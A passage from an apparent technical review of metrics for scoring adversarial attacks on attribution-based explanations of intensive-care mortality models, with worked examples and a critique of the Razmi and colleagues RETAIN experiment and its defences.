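Suppose a different attacker reverses the sign of only the two smallest attributions, those for heart rate at hours 1 and 2, from +0.05 to −0.05. To keep the total at 1.3, the attacker also raises the attribution for lactate at hour 4 from 0.8 to 1.0.

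| Measure | Original attack | Attack on the two smallest values |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned top-9 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Signed top-9 overlap | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Sign-flip score F | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Each attack reverses the sign of two of the nine nonzero cells, so their signed overlaps are identical. Their sign-flip scores differ because one attack reverses two of the patient's main findings, while the other reverses two values that hardly anyone would look at.

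The zero-sum constraint keeps F below 1 for this patient. To reverse every attribution without shrinking any, an attacker would have to turn the 1.9 of positive attributions into −1.9. The total must still be 1.3, so the new positive attributions would have to add up to 3.2. F would then be 2 × 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 1.9 + 3.2), or 0.66, the highest score any prediction-preserving attack on this explanation can reach. In general, the limit is A ÷ (A + |T|), where A is the sum of the clean absolute values and T is the signed total. Patients whose risk is far from the base value tend to have lower limits, so the limit is worth reporting next to the score.

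If the display adds up each variable's attributions over the hours, the score should use those sums. The sum for systolic pressure goes from −0.6 to +0.4 and the sum for heart rate from +0.8 to −0.2, while lactate stays at 1.1, which gives F = 0.29.

For methods that never produce negative values, such as standard attention weights, F is always 0 and signed overlap is the same as unsigned overlap for nonzero cells. A study should mark the sign-flip score as not applicable here, since a 0 would look like perfect stability. The attacker's shift of the lactate peak from hour 4 to hour 3 also adds nothing to the score, because both cells stayed positive.

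## Scoring changes over time

Top-K overlap changes when the lactate peak moves from hour 4 to hour 3, but the score doesn't show whether the peak moved or disappeared.

Top-K overlap normally uses a flat list, which ranks every cell in the grid together. Razmi and colleagues argue that attributions for different variables are comparable within a single time point, as when a clinician weighs the latest lactate against the latest blood pressure. A flat list also ranks lactate at hour 4 against heart rate at hour 1. Cells from the most recent hours usually rank highest, because attributions tend to grow as the onset of disease approaches. In the worked example, the patient's three largest attributions are all at hour 4. With 19 variables, the last two hours of a record contain 38 cells, enough to fill a top-20 list. If they do fill it, an attacker could change the attributions in earlier hours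 without affecting the score, as long as the new ones stayed small.

A small shift in time can also look like a completely new explanation. Suppose a second attacker takes the worked patient's clean grid, moves every attribution one hour earlier and puts the old hour 1 values in hour 4. The total is still 1.3, and each variable keeps the same values in nearly the same order. But the three largest cells are now at hour 3, so the top-3 overlap with the clean explanation is 0.

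### Time-weighted signed top-K overlap

Razmi and colleagues' answer to the first two problems is to make a separate top-K list for each time point. They compute the signed top-K overlap at each time point and add up the results, with weights for how much each time matters. They call this the asymmetrical signed top-K intersection. Written as a share, it is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_T s_T

where s_t is the signed top-K overlap at time t, w_t is the weight for that time, and the weights add up to 1.

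For the worked patient, with K = 1 and most of the weight on the last hour:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean attribution | Heart rate, +0.05 | Lactate, +0.1 | Heart rate, +0.3 | Lactate, +0.8 |
| Largest attacked attribution | Heart rate, +0.05 | Lactate, +0.1 | Lactate, +0.8 | Heart rate, −0.6 |
| Signed overlap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

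The score is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, while the unweighted mean of the four overlaps is 0.5. The mean is higher because it fully counts agreement in two quiet hours, when the largest attributions were only 0.05 and 0.1. The unweighted mean would be much more misleading in a long record. If an attack replaced everything in the last 2 of 48 hours and left the rest alone, the mean would be 0.96.

The score still depends on K. For the worked patient, it rises from 0.2 with K = 1 to 0.35 with K = 2 and 0.5 with K = 3. With K = 3 every variable is on every list, so the score only measures how many attributions kept their sign. Even the clean explanation would then score only 0.9 against itself, because Razmi and colleagues' rule doesn't count its three zeros as agreement. It makes sense to keep K well below the number of variables. It also makes sense to correct for zeros, either by leaving out hours with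 fewer than K nonzero attributions or by dividing the score by the clean explanation's score against itself.

Separate lists for each hour don't solve the problem of small delays. The attack that moved everything one hour earlier scores 0 with K = 1, because a different variable comes first in every hour. By this measure it did more damage than the original attack, although it reversed no signs.

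### Where the weights come from

Razmi and colleagues suggest two sources for the weights, one of which is background knowledge. For example, the hours before the onset of disease could get more weight. They say clinicians consider these hours more significant, which is plausible, but they cite no study of clinicians. Onset is also known only in retrospect, so the weights for a live prediction would have to depend on how long before the prediction each reading was taken. The right weights probably differ between cardiac arrest and gradual kidney failure.

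The other source is the model. They suggest taking 100 random clean records, adding up the attributions of all variables at each time point and averaging the sums over the records. As they describe it, this uses signed values, so positive and negative attributions can cancel. At hour 4 the worked patient's clean attributions have a total size of 1.7, but their signed sum is only 0.7. Here is how the score for the same attack changes with the weights, using the patient's own clean grid in place of an average over 100 records:

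| Weights | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Chosen by hand | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| From signed sums | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| From absolute sums | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

Cancellation between positive and negative attributions can leave an hour with large attributions almost no weight. In the attacked grid, the signed sum for hour 4 is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.1, compared with 1.0 for hour 3. If the weights were based on records like this, hour 4 would get almost no weight, although its absolute values add up to 1.3, more than those of any other hour. Averaging over patients causes further cancellation, because some patients have mostly positive attributions and others mostly negative ones. In a dataset where most patients survive, the average for an hour could even be negative,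 and agreement in that hour would then lower the score. Summing absolute values avoids these problems.

The weights still depend on the model, even with absolute values. If the model wrongly gives little importance to the hours just after surgery, those hours get almost no weight, and an attack on their attributions hardly affects the score. RETAIN, the network that Razmi and colleagues attacked, processes a record backwards in time so that recent visits are likely to get more attention. Its weights would therefore partly reflect that design choice. An attacker who can alter the model could also change the weights, so researchers should compute them from the original model and keep them fixed.

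Publishing the overlap for each time point next to the weighted score is safest, because readers can then apply other weights to the four values 1, 1, 0 and 0.

### Wasserstein distance and its two readings

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Razmi and colleagues compute it separately for each variable, because different variables aren't directly comparable over time, and add up the results. They chose it because they considered it a good way to compare changes in time series, but its suitability depends on which quantities are treated as the earth and the distance.

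Under one reading, a variable's attributions are an unordered sample. The distance is then measured along the scale of attribution values. For two samples of equal size, it is the average gap between their values after sorting both. In the worked example, the patient's lactate attributions are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 before the attack and 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 after it. The two lists are identical once sorted, so the distance is 0, and it would still be 0 if the attacker had moved the peak to hour 1.

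The other reading treats the hours as locations and the attributions as the amounts of earth at each one. The attack moved 0.6 of lactate's attribution by one hour, so the distance is 0.6 attribution-hours. If the attacker had moved the same 0.6 to hour 1, it would be 1.8. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, use this reading to limit how far an attacker may alter a heart tracing. For a single variable it has a simple formula:

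W = |A₁ − B₁| + |A₂ − B₂| + … + |A_T − B_T|

where A_t is the running total of the clean values up to time t, and B_t is the running total of the altered ones.

| Lactate | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean running total | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Attacked running total | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Razmi and colleagues' formula passes the two sequences of attributions to the distance without specifying whether the hours are locations, so it is unclear which reading they used. The lead author's dissertation, *Defensive Machine Learning Techniques for Countering Adversarial Attacks* (Razmi Marani, 2023), describes the measure in the same words. Their interest in time series suggests that they meant the hours to be locations, and two of the paper's four authors, Xiong and Lou, also wrote the work on heart tracings. But it is easy to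 compute the other version by accident, because *wasserstein_distance* in SciPy, a widely used Python library, accepts two lists of numbers and treats them as samples. To use hours as locations, the user has to supply the hours as the values and the attributions as weights.

That second call would fail for much of the explanation for the patient in the worked example. SciPy requires the weights to sum to a positive number, but the attributions for systolic pressure sum to −0.6 before the attack, and those for heart rate sum to −0.2 after it. The version that measures time therefore needs extra work, whereas the sample reading, which ignores time, accepts negative values.

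### Negative values and unequal totals

The earth mover's distance assumes that the amounts being moved are not negative. The running-total formula still gives a number when some attributions are negative, but the number can mislead. Suppose a variable has attributions of +0.4 at hour 3 and −0.4 at hour 4, and an attack changes both to 0. The formula gives 0.4 attribution-hours, as if the attack had moved the +0.4 one hour later to cancel the −0.4, when it actually removed attributions with a total absolute value of 0.8.

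Unequal totals cause a different error, in which the score depends on how early a change occurred even though nothing moved in time. In the worked patient, heart rate at hour 4 fell by 1.0 and heart rate did not change at any other hour, so the two running totals differ by 1.0 in the last hour and the formula gives 1.0. If the same fall had happened at hour 1, the totals would differ by 1.0 in all four hours and the formula would give 4.0.

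SciPy avoids unequal totals by rescaling both sets of weights to add up to 1. One example in its documentation has weights of 3 and 1 in one distribution and 2 and 2 in the other, at locations 0 and 1. Without rescaling, the distance would be 1, because one unit moves one step, but the function returns 0.25 because that unit is a quarter of the total. For the worked patient's lactate, it would give 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or 0.55 hours, instead of 0.6 attribution-hours. Rescaling also hides changes in size, so an attack that halved every lactate attribution would score 0.

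A better approach is probably to separate the positive attributions from the negative ones, match as much as possible within each group, and report what remains unmatched as a second number. In the worked patient:

1. For lactate, 0.6 moved by one hour and nothing is unmatched.
2. For systolic pressure, 0.5 of negative attribution disappeared and 0.5 of positive attribution appeared, so 1.0 is unmatched.
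3. For heart rate, 0.4 of positive attribution disappeared and 0.6 of negative attribution appeared, so 1.0 is unmatched.

The result is 0.6 attribution-hours of movement and 2.0 units of attribution that appeared or disappeared. Adding the raw formula's results for the three variables would give 2.6, which mixes these two quantities. Combining them into a single number requires a clinical judgement about how many hours attribution has to move for the change to be as bad as losing that attribution.

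### Giving credit for near misses

Kamath and colleagues approached the problem from the side of top-K overlap, in work on images. Let S be the set of top K pixels in the clean explanation and T the set in the attacked one. For a tolerance of w pixels, N_w(T) contains every pixel in T along with the square of side 2w + 1 around each. They define two scores:

- Locality-sensitive precision is the share of pixels in S that are also in N_w(T).
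- Locality-sensitive recall is the share of pixels in T that are also in N_w(S).

With w = 0, both are ordinary top-K overlap. Increasing w can raise the scores but never lower them.

They argue that ordinary overlap makes harmless noise look like an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, random noise reduced the top-100 overlap for integrated gradients to 0.54, while a deliberate attack with the same limit on each pixel reduced it to about 0.4. On larger photographs from ImageNet, random noise reduced the top-1,000 overlap to 0.26, but recall with a tolerance of three pixels was 0.71.

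The deliberate attack also looks much weaker when scored with a tolerance. A one-pixel tolerance raised the score from about 40 percent to above 90 percent on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the attack mostly caused small local shifts.

Some of that rise would occur even if the explanations had nothing in common. If the top 100 of an image's 784 pixels were scattered at random, nearly 70 percent of the image would lie within one pixel of them, so two unrelated explanations would score nearly 0.7 with the tolerance and only 0.13 without it. Real explanations are more clustered, which lowers the 0.7 figure, but a score above 0.9 is still less impressive than it would be if unrelated explanations scored only 0.13.

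They also asked people to compare pairs of explanation maps for photographs of flowers, and report that 70 percent of the results agreed with the tolerant score and 30 percent with ordinary overlap. That overstates the support, because they counted participants who preferred the altered map to the original as agreeing with the tolerant score. When they redesigned the attack to lower the tolerant score directly, it did worse than the original attack. They take this to mean that such attacks need new ideas. High scores may therefore partly reflect the lack of a good attack so far.

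### Tolerance in time only

The following version for patient records is an adaptation, which Kamath and colleagues did not test. A cell matches if the same variable appears in the other explanation's top K within w hours:

N_w(v, t) = {(v, s) : |s − t| ≤ w}

Here v is the variable and t is the hour. For the signed version, the two cells must also have the same sign. Each cell should match only one other, or a single peak at hour 3 could match peaks at both hour 2 and hour 4.

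With a tolerance of one hour, the unsigned top-3 overlap for the patient in the worked example rises from 2/3 to 1, because lactate at hour 3 now matches lactate at hour 4. The signed overlap rises only from 0 to 1/3, because blood pressure and heart rate still have the wrong signs. In the attack that moved everything one hour earlier, the signed overlap rises from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Original attack | Everything one hour earlier |
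|---|---|---|
| Signed top-3 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Time-weighted signed top-1 overlap | 0.2 | 0 |
| Signed top-3 overlap, one hour's tolerance | 0.33 | 1 |

Only the last of the three measures shows that the original attack changed the meaning of the variables and that the other changed only their timing.

The tolerance must never extend across variables. In the worked patient's grid, systolic pressure is next to heart rate. If we used a square of neighbouring cells, as for pixels, heart rate's new negative attribution would match systolic pressure's lost negative one, and systolic pressure's new positive attribution would match heart rate's lost positive one. The signed overlap would be a perfect 1 despite both reversals.

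Tolerance in time also makes unrelated explanations more likely to match, although this matters less in a long record. A record of 19 variables over 48 hours has 912 cells, and with 20 top cells and a tolerance of one hour, at most 60 of them would count as a match. In the small grid for the patient in the worked example, 6 of the 12 cells would count.

### When an hour matters

Shifting attribution by an hour is probably harmless when the timing of the data is no more precise than an hour. A nurse, for example, may chart a reading some time after taking it. If the laboratory measures lactate every six hours and the software repeats the last result until the next one arrives, the cells for hours 3 and 4 may hold the same result. Moving attribution between them changes nothing that a clinician could act on. The same is true of a slow trend, such as kidney function declining over several days.

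A shift in attribution matters when it changes the order of events. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, give the example of a drop in blood pressure that precedes a cardiac arrest. They also warn that poor handling of time could lead people to confuse the effects of treatment with real deterioration. If a patient starts a drug to raise blood pressure at 10:00, a low reading at 9:30 is a reason for the drug, and a low reading at 10:30 is a sign that it isn't working. An attack that moved the attribution from the first reading to the second would change the meaning of the explanation, even though the shift would be only an hour.

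The direction of a shift also matters, because moving the lactate peak earlier makes a current problem look like a fading one. The attack that moved everything earlier is worse in this respect than the original attack, since it leaves almost nothing at hour 4. Its perfect score with the tolerance correctly reflects the signs and variables, but a clinician might conclude that the danger had passed.

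Combining a tolerance with heavy weights on the last hour is especially risky, because evidence from another hour can then receive the last hour's weight. If the time-weighted score for the original attack also accepted a match one hour away, it would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, because lactate at hour 3 would receive the full 0.6 for hour 4.

One time step could be five minutes in one dataset and the months between two clinic visits in another, so a study should set the tolerance in clock time, separately for each variable if necessary. It should not match time points on opposite sides of an event such as the start of a drug. Reporting the score both with and without the tolerance shows how much of the agreement depends on it.

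### Explainers that handle time badly

All these measures assume that the clean explanation places importance at the right times. Yadav and Subbian tested this assumption with 14 explanation methods on a model that predicts, every five minutes, whether an intensive-care patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. A week's record has 231 variables at 2,016 time points, or 465,696 cells. They inspected explanations by eye for only two patients, so their findings show what can go wrong but not how often.

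Methods that remove or shuffle inputs often produced explanations influenced by later readings. The explanation of a noon prediction could depend on the 1 p.m. readings, which the model could not have used because the researchers had blocked it from looking ahead. With such a method, an attacker could change the explanation of an old prediction by altering a newer reading, and the explanation could also change without any attack as new data arrived. Cutting the record off at the time of the prediction before running the explainer would prevent both.

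Filling in missing values can cause a similar leak. Razmi and colleagues replaced them with an average across all time points. If that was the patient's own average, a value filled in at hour 3 included information from hour 40.

Gradient and SHAP methods had the opposite problem in Yadav and Subbian's study, assigning most of the attribution to the current time point and very little to earlier ones. Weights derived from such explanations would fall almost entirely on the last time point, so the time-weighted score would barely measure changes over time. The explanations also differed greatly between predictions five minutes apart, so a study should compare clean and attacked explanations for exactly the same prediction time.

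RETAIN's attributions were smoother, but large ones tended to emerge only after the circulation had failed. This counts against the suggestion that a model such as RETAIN could supply the weights, because clinicians would give more weight to the hours before onset. The attributions also covered a narrow range, so tiny changes could decide which variables make the top K.

Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn a mask over the record, such as DynaMask, because they are designed to produce explanations that change smoothly over time. Smoothness would help an explanation do well on the measures in this section, but the explanation could still be wrong. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, which proposes a competing method, tested DynaMask on five models with 48-hour records. For all five, removing the inputs that DynaMask marked as important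 changed the predictions less than removing those chosen by integrated gradients. DynaMask was also no better than chance at picking out readings that a standard severity score for organ failure would flag. Fan and colleagues found that another method, DeepLIFT, did worse than a random choice of inputs in three of nine combinations of model and task.

Irregular sampling affects the measures as well as the explainers, because the formulas above also assume dense, regular data. The Wasserstein formula can use real times if each difference between the running totals is multiplied by the time until the next reading. Top-K lists can leave out cells with no measurement, so that filled-in values don't count as findings. But if only one variable was measured at 3 a.m., it will top that hour's list before and after almost any attack, and the signed overlap will be 1 unless its sign changes. An hour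 like that should get little weight, even if it is close to the onset of disease.

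## What the metrics showed in an attack on intensive-care records

Razmi and colleagues devised the signed overlap, its time-weighted version and their Wasserstein measure for a single experiment, which they presented at the machine learning conference ECML PKDD in 2023. They describe it as the first attack on explanations for sequential health records. Most of the results appear only as charts, so the directions of the effects are clearer than their sizes.

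### The patients and the model

Razmi and colleagues trained the model to predict death using records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. The dataset had 3,177 positive samples (deaths) and 30,344 negative ones, each with 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours. They used 80 percent of the data for training and the rest for testing. They also removed outliers with a rule based on the interquartile range and filled the gaps. Some of the most extreme readings in intensive care are genuine, so removing outliers may have deleted evidence that a clinician would expect to find in the explanation.

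The model's AUROC was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who died had a 92 percent chance of getting a higher score than one who survived. Its accuracy was 0.86, which is lower than the 0.91 that a model would get by predicting survival for everyone. If the test set had the same share of deaths as the whole dataset, this accuracy and the reported F1 score of 0.57 imply that the model predicted death for about 23 percent of patients, and that only about four in ten of those died. The attack preserves the predicted class, so many of the explanations for a predicted death would belong to patients who survived.

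It is not entirely clear which outcome the model predicted. Razmi Marani's dissertation describes the task as predicting mortality and, a few lines later, as predicting heart failure. The paper describes it as mortality prediction, but its example explanation is for a patient with heart failure.

### How RETAIN computes a contribution

The model under attack was RETAIN, which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, developed on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients over eight years. It was built for histories of separate visits, and Razmi and colleagues treated each hour in intensive care as a visit. It produces a prediction in three steps:

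1. It converts the 19 readings for each hour into a longer list of numbers, here 128, by multiplying them by a matrix of learned weights.
2. Two recurrent networks, which carry information from one hour to the next, compute the attention weights. One network produces a single weight for each hour, and the other produces a weight for each of the 128 numbers.
3. It multiplies the numbers by both sets of weights, adds up the results over all hours and converts the total into a score for each class.

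In RETAIN, the earlier formula therefore gives each reading's contribution. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020), which adapts RETAIN to forecast glucose levels in people with diabetes, splits that formula into a coefficient and the reading.

Suppose a patient's heart rate at hour 4 is 0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, and its coefficient is 0.8. Its contribution is their product, 0.4, as in the worked patient's clean grid. The coefficient depends on the attention weights, which also depend on other readings. If a change elsewhere in the record moves the coefficient to −1.2, the contribution becomes −0.6 with the heart rate unchanged. A clinician who checked the recorded heart rate against the monitor would find that they match.

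Under this formula, a reading of 0 always has a contribution of 0, which is a problem even for clean explanations. Razmi and colleagues scaled each variable to make its lowest value in the data 0, so the patient with the lowest systolic pressure in the dataset would get no attribution for it. The low pressure can still affect the prediction through the attention weights, but it can't appear in a top-K list with a nonzero value. Such an explanation describes the patient poorly even if an attack leaves it unchanged.

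### What the attacker tried to do

The attack was the targeted version described earlier, with a penalty on the total change to the record. The penalty is weighted by γ, so a larger γ should produce smaller changes.

The search minimises a distance between explanations, and Razmi and colleagues score the result with three other measures. This is a strength of the experiment, because the design of the attack doesn't guarantee a good overlap score.

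Two omissions make the scores harder to interpret. Razmi and colleagues don't specify whether the reference in the charts came from a random patient or the average for the other class. A random patient would usually be another survivor, whose explanation might resemble the clean one from the start. The researchers also count an attempt as a failure if the search can't restore the original class, but they don't report how many attempts failed. If the charts leave out the failures, they make the attack look more reliable than it was.

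### The targeted ratios

Razmi and colleagues report all three scores as targeted ratios, which divide the comparison to the reference explanation by the comparison to the clean one. The attack succeeds on the two overlap scores if the ratio is above 1, and on the Wasserstein measure if it is below 1, because that measure is a distance.

For the worked patient, the reference explanation from earlier puts 1.3 on systolic pressure at hour 4 and 0 everywhere else. These are the signed overlaps:

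| K | Attacked and reference | Attacked and clean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | Undefined |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

With K = 3, the attack does as well as possible. It removes all signed agreement with the clean explanation and matches the only nonzero cell in the reference. But the ratio is undefined in exactly this case, so a study that drops undefined ratios would discard its most successful attacks. With K = 4 the same attack is a tie, and with K = 5 it is a clear failure.

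The attack on this patient also fails by the Wasserstein ratio. Under the running-total formula, the attacked explanation is 3.85 from the reference and 2.6 from the clean explanation, which gives a ratio of 1.48. Treating the attributions as unordered samples gives 1.5. However, the attack did move the explanation closer to the reference, from a distance of 4.85 to 3.85.

The ratio leaves out that starting distance. In this invented example, three patients have the same ratio with K = 20:

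| | Clean and reference | Attacked and reference | Attacked and clean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Patient Q | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Patient R | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 |

The attack created most of the resemblance to the reference explanation for patient P, whereas patient Q's explanation already had most of that resemblance before the attack. Patient R's new explanation resembles neither the reference nor the clean explanation, so the attacker replaced the old explanation but failed to produce the chosen one.

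An attack can count as a success under the Wasserstein ratio even when it moves the explanation away from its target, the reference explanation. If the clean explanation is at a distance of 5 from the reference, and the attacked one is 10 from the reference and 11 from the clean explanation, the ratio is 0.91, which counts as a success although the distance to the reference has doubled.

Ratios with small denominators also dominate averages. An attacked explanation that shares 12 of its top 20 cells with the reference and 1 with the clean explanation has a ratio of 12. If nine other patients have ratios of 0.5, the average is 1.65, although the attack failed for those nine. The medians that Razmi and colleagues use in their test of defences avoid this problem.

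It would be better to report both parts of the ratio and the overlap between the clean explanation and the reference. All three numbers exist for every patient, even when the ratio is undefined. The third matters because random noise scored nearly as high as the attack in the LowVar results of Wang and colleagues, so most of the attack's agreement with the reference probably existed before the attack.

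### How the scores varied with the penalty

Razmi and colleagues compared three versions of the attack at several values of γ. The versions differ in how they keep the prediction stable, but they scored very similarly on all three measures. Reducing γ, which lets the attacker change more of the record, improved the scores.

The chart's caption gets this relationship backwards. It attributes the better scores to "a lower perturbation achieved by a smaller γ", but in both the text and the formula a smaller γ permits larger changes, because the attacker is minimising a quantity in which γ multiplies the size of the change. The dissertation repeats the error. Another figure, meant to show how small and sparse the changes are, presents one patient's record before and after the attack. Its caption gives γ = 5 and the text gives γ = 0.5, a tenfold difference in the penalty.

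A chart of the scores against γ is also hard to compare with other work, because γ has no units and its effect depends on the other terms in the objective. Plotting the scores against the changes the attacker made would avoid this problem.

### Why a large K misleads

To test the choice of K, Razmi and colleagues set γ to 0, which removes any penalty for changing the record. They found that the scores depended on K, and they recommend small values. On average, the attacker's changes were concentrated in the last hours of the record, where the attributions were largest. Many attributions from earlier hours were close to zero, so a large K adds many cells that had little influence on the prediction and that the attacker changed little.

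Suppose an attack reverses the signs of the 20 largest of a patient's 912 attributions and leaves the rest unchanged. If the positive and negative values among those 20 cancel out, the sum of all the attributions doesn't change. The signed overlap with the clean explanation is 0 with K = 20, 0.80 with K = 100 and 0.96 with K = 500. Every attribution that a clinician would have noticed now has the opposite sign, but with K = 500 the explanation would appear almost unchanged.

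A large K can also change whether an attack counts as successful under the targeted ratio. If an attacked explanation shares 15 of its top 20 cells with the reference and 5 with the clean explanation, the ratio is 3. Increasing K to 100 adds 80 cells with tiny attributions. If all 80 match both explanations, the ratio falls to 95 ÷ 85, or 1.12. If all 80 match the clean explanation but only half match the reference, the ratio falls to 55 ÷ 85, or 0.65, and the attack goes from a strong success to a failure.

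Yadav and Subbian found almost no attribution in the early hours, but they used gradient and SHAP methods, not RETAIN, so their finding supports the general warning more than the particular result. How quickly attributions fade with time probably depends on the model and the task, so a K that suits RETAIN could be wrong for another model.

The K test used an attacker with no penalty on changes, so the same values of K may not suit a more restricted attack. Razmi and colleagues used smaller values of K for the time-weighted overlap, where each list is drawn from only 19 variables.

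### Detection rate as a companion measure

An attack that produces a convincing false explanation is less of a threat if the hospital's software flags the altered record. Razmi and colleagues therefore ran the attacked records through the detector from Wang, Tang and colleagues' *RADAR*, which was built to find health records altered to change a prediction. The detector looks for anomalies in both the record and the model's output. It caught 100 percent of ordinary attacks on RETAIN's predictions but far fewer of the attacks on explanations. Razmi and colleagues show the rates only in a chart, but Razmi Marani's dissertation reports that, with a good choice of attack, two thirds of the attacked records escaped detection.

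The three versions of the attack had similar overlap and Wasserstein scores and differed mainly in how often RADAR detected them. The detection rate also varied with γ and was higher where the attacker could change more. The attack therefore tended to be easiest to detect at the settings with the best scores, and combining the best score from one setting with the lowest detection rate from another would describe an attack that nobody carried out.

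The detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, which the text of the paper doesn't give. Catching a third of attacks would be useful if RADAR flagged 1 percent of clean records, but worthless if it also flagged a third of clean records. In a hospital where almost all records are genuine, even a 1 percent rate could produce many more false alarms than real detections.

Razmi and colleagues conclude that detectors designed for conventional attacks are ineffective against this one. That fairly describes RADAR in this experiment, but RADAR is only one detector, and one of its developers, Li Xiong, also co-wrote the attack paper. RADAR wasn't designed to look for altered explanations, and a detector trained on examples of this attack might do considerably better.

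### Denoising compared with SmoothGrad

Razmi and colleagues also proposed a defence that uses an autoencoder trained only on clean records. The autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each new record, and RETAIN explains the rebuilt version. Rebuilding should remove the attacker's changes because they don't fit the patterns in clean data.

The comparison method, SmoothGrad, used 50 noisy copies of each record at a noise level of 0.1, so it needed 50 explanations for each patient, while the autoencoder needed one. On 100 samples, the autoencoder did better on all three measures. A defender wants a lower overlap ratio and a higher Wasserstein ratio, the reverse of what an attacker wants.

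The dissertation reports an improvement of 0.4 over SmoothGrad on the top-K measure. This measure is the targeted ratio, so the figure does not mean that 40 percent more of the important features survive the attack. An attacked explanation that shares 7 of its top 20 cells with the reference and 5 with the clean explanation has a ratio of 1.4. If a defence changes these counts to 6 and 6, the ratio falls to 1.0. An improvement of 0.4 could therefore come from a change of one cell in each count or from a much larger change, and readers cannot tell which without the two overlaps.

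The dissertation adds that Razmi Marani passed both the original and the attacked record through the autoencoder and compared the explanations of the two outputs. This tests whether the defended system gives the same explanation with and without an attack, but not whether that explanation is good. The explanations would also match if the autoencoder turned every record into the same average patient, which would make it clinically useless.

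That risk is realistic in intensive care because the autoencoder removes sudden, isolated changes, and a sudden fall in blood pressure may be a sign of tampering or of a haemorrhage. The paper doesn't report how far denoising moves the explanations of clean records or how much it reduces the model's AUROC, and a hospital would want both figures to judge the defence. Razmi and colleagues also generated the attacks against the undefended model, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

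### What later studies have repeated

No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment on the same records and model, although Razmi and colleagues released their code. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues later attacked models that use health records, but they targeted the predicted order of survival, not the explanation. *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* outlines how someone might falsify explanations in digital twins, which are computer models of a patient or hospital updated with live data. It builds its scenario from existing frameworks and doesn't test the 2023 results.

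The closest successor is the 2026 attack on time series by Bohan Wang and colleagues, including Li Xiong, who also worked on the 2023 paper. It supports the broader claim that an attacker can control explanations of medical time series. However, it is an explanation-preserving attack, which has the opposite goal, and it doesn't use hospital charts. It also scores explanations without regard to sign. Wang and colleagues call their study the first assessment of how well time-series explainers resist attack, and don't cite the 2023 paper. Both papers' claims to be first may be compatible if "explainer" means a separate method applied to a model, since RETAIN's contributions come from the model itself.

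Razmi Marani calls the use of RETAIN a proof of concept and recommends testing more advanced models. One candidate is *GARLIC* (2026), an intensive-care model whose built-in attributions distinguish signals that raise the risk from those that suggest stability. In patients without sepsis, it sometimes highlights one stable reading over similar ones for no clear reason. The GARLIC paper proposes smoothing the attention weights over time to reduce isolated spikes. This might also make the explanations harder to manipulate, but testing that would require the signed and time-weighted scores, because GARLIC's attributions can be positive or negative and change over time.

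## Relating scores to what clinicians read and do

The scores in Razmi and colleagues' experiment measure how far an attack moved a model's attributions, but not whether a doctor would have treated anyone differently. An attack can harm a patient through a clinician only if the change appears on the screen and the clinician reads it and acts on it. A metric can account for what the screen shows and, roughly, how clinicians interpret it, but finding out what they do takes an experiment.

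### Matching K to the display

K should equal the number of factors on the screen. *HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a prototype that helps doctors who aren't liver specialists decide which patients to refer. For each patient, the prototype lists the five factors with the largest absolute SHAP attributions and flags each reading as above, within or below the normal range. Tokatlı chose five because that many fit in one panel and a one-sentence summary. Across three models, the five features ranked highest overall accounted for 58 to 73 percent of the average absolute attribution. The screen would leave out somewhat less than the remaining 27 to 42 percent, because the prototype chooses the five factors separately for each patient.

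Suppose a doctor's screen shows a patient's top five factors. The fifth has an attribution of 0.20, and the next three have 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. An attacker changes the sixth from +0.10 to −0.10 and adds 0.10 to each of the two below it, so the total stays the same. The signed overlap is 1 with K = 5 and 0.88 with K = 8, but the doctor sees the same screen. The hidden sixth factor may still matter to the prediction. If the five on the screen account for 58 percent of a patient's total, the sixth can account for up to 11.6 percent, as much as the average factor on the screen.

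A tiny change can also alter what clinicians see. If the screen shows only the top five factors, with the fifth at 0.20 and the sixth at 0.19, raising the sixth by 0.02 makes it replace the fifth. It therefore helps to report the gap between the last factor shown and the first one hidden.

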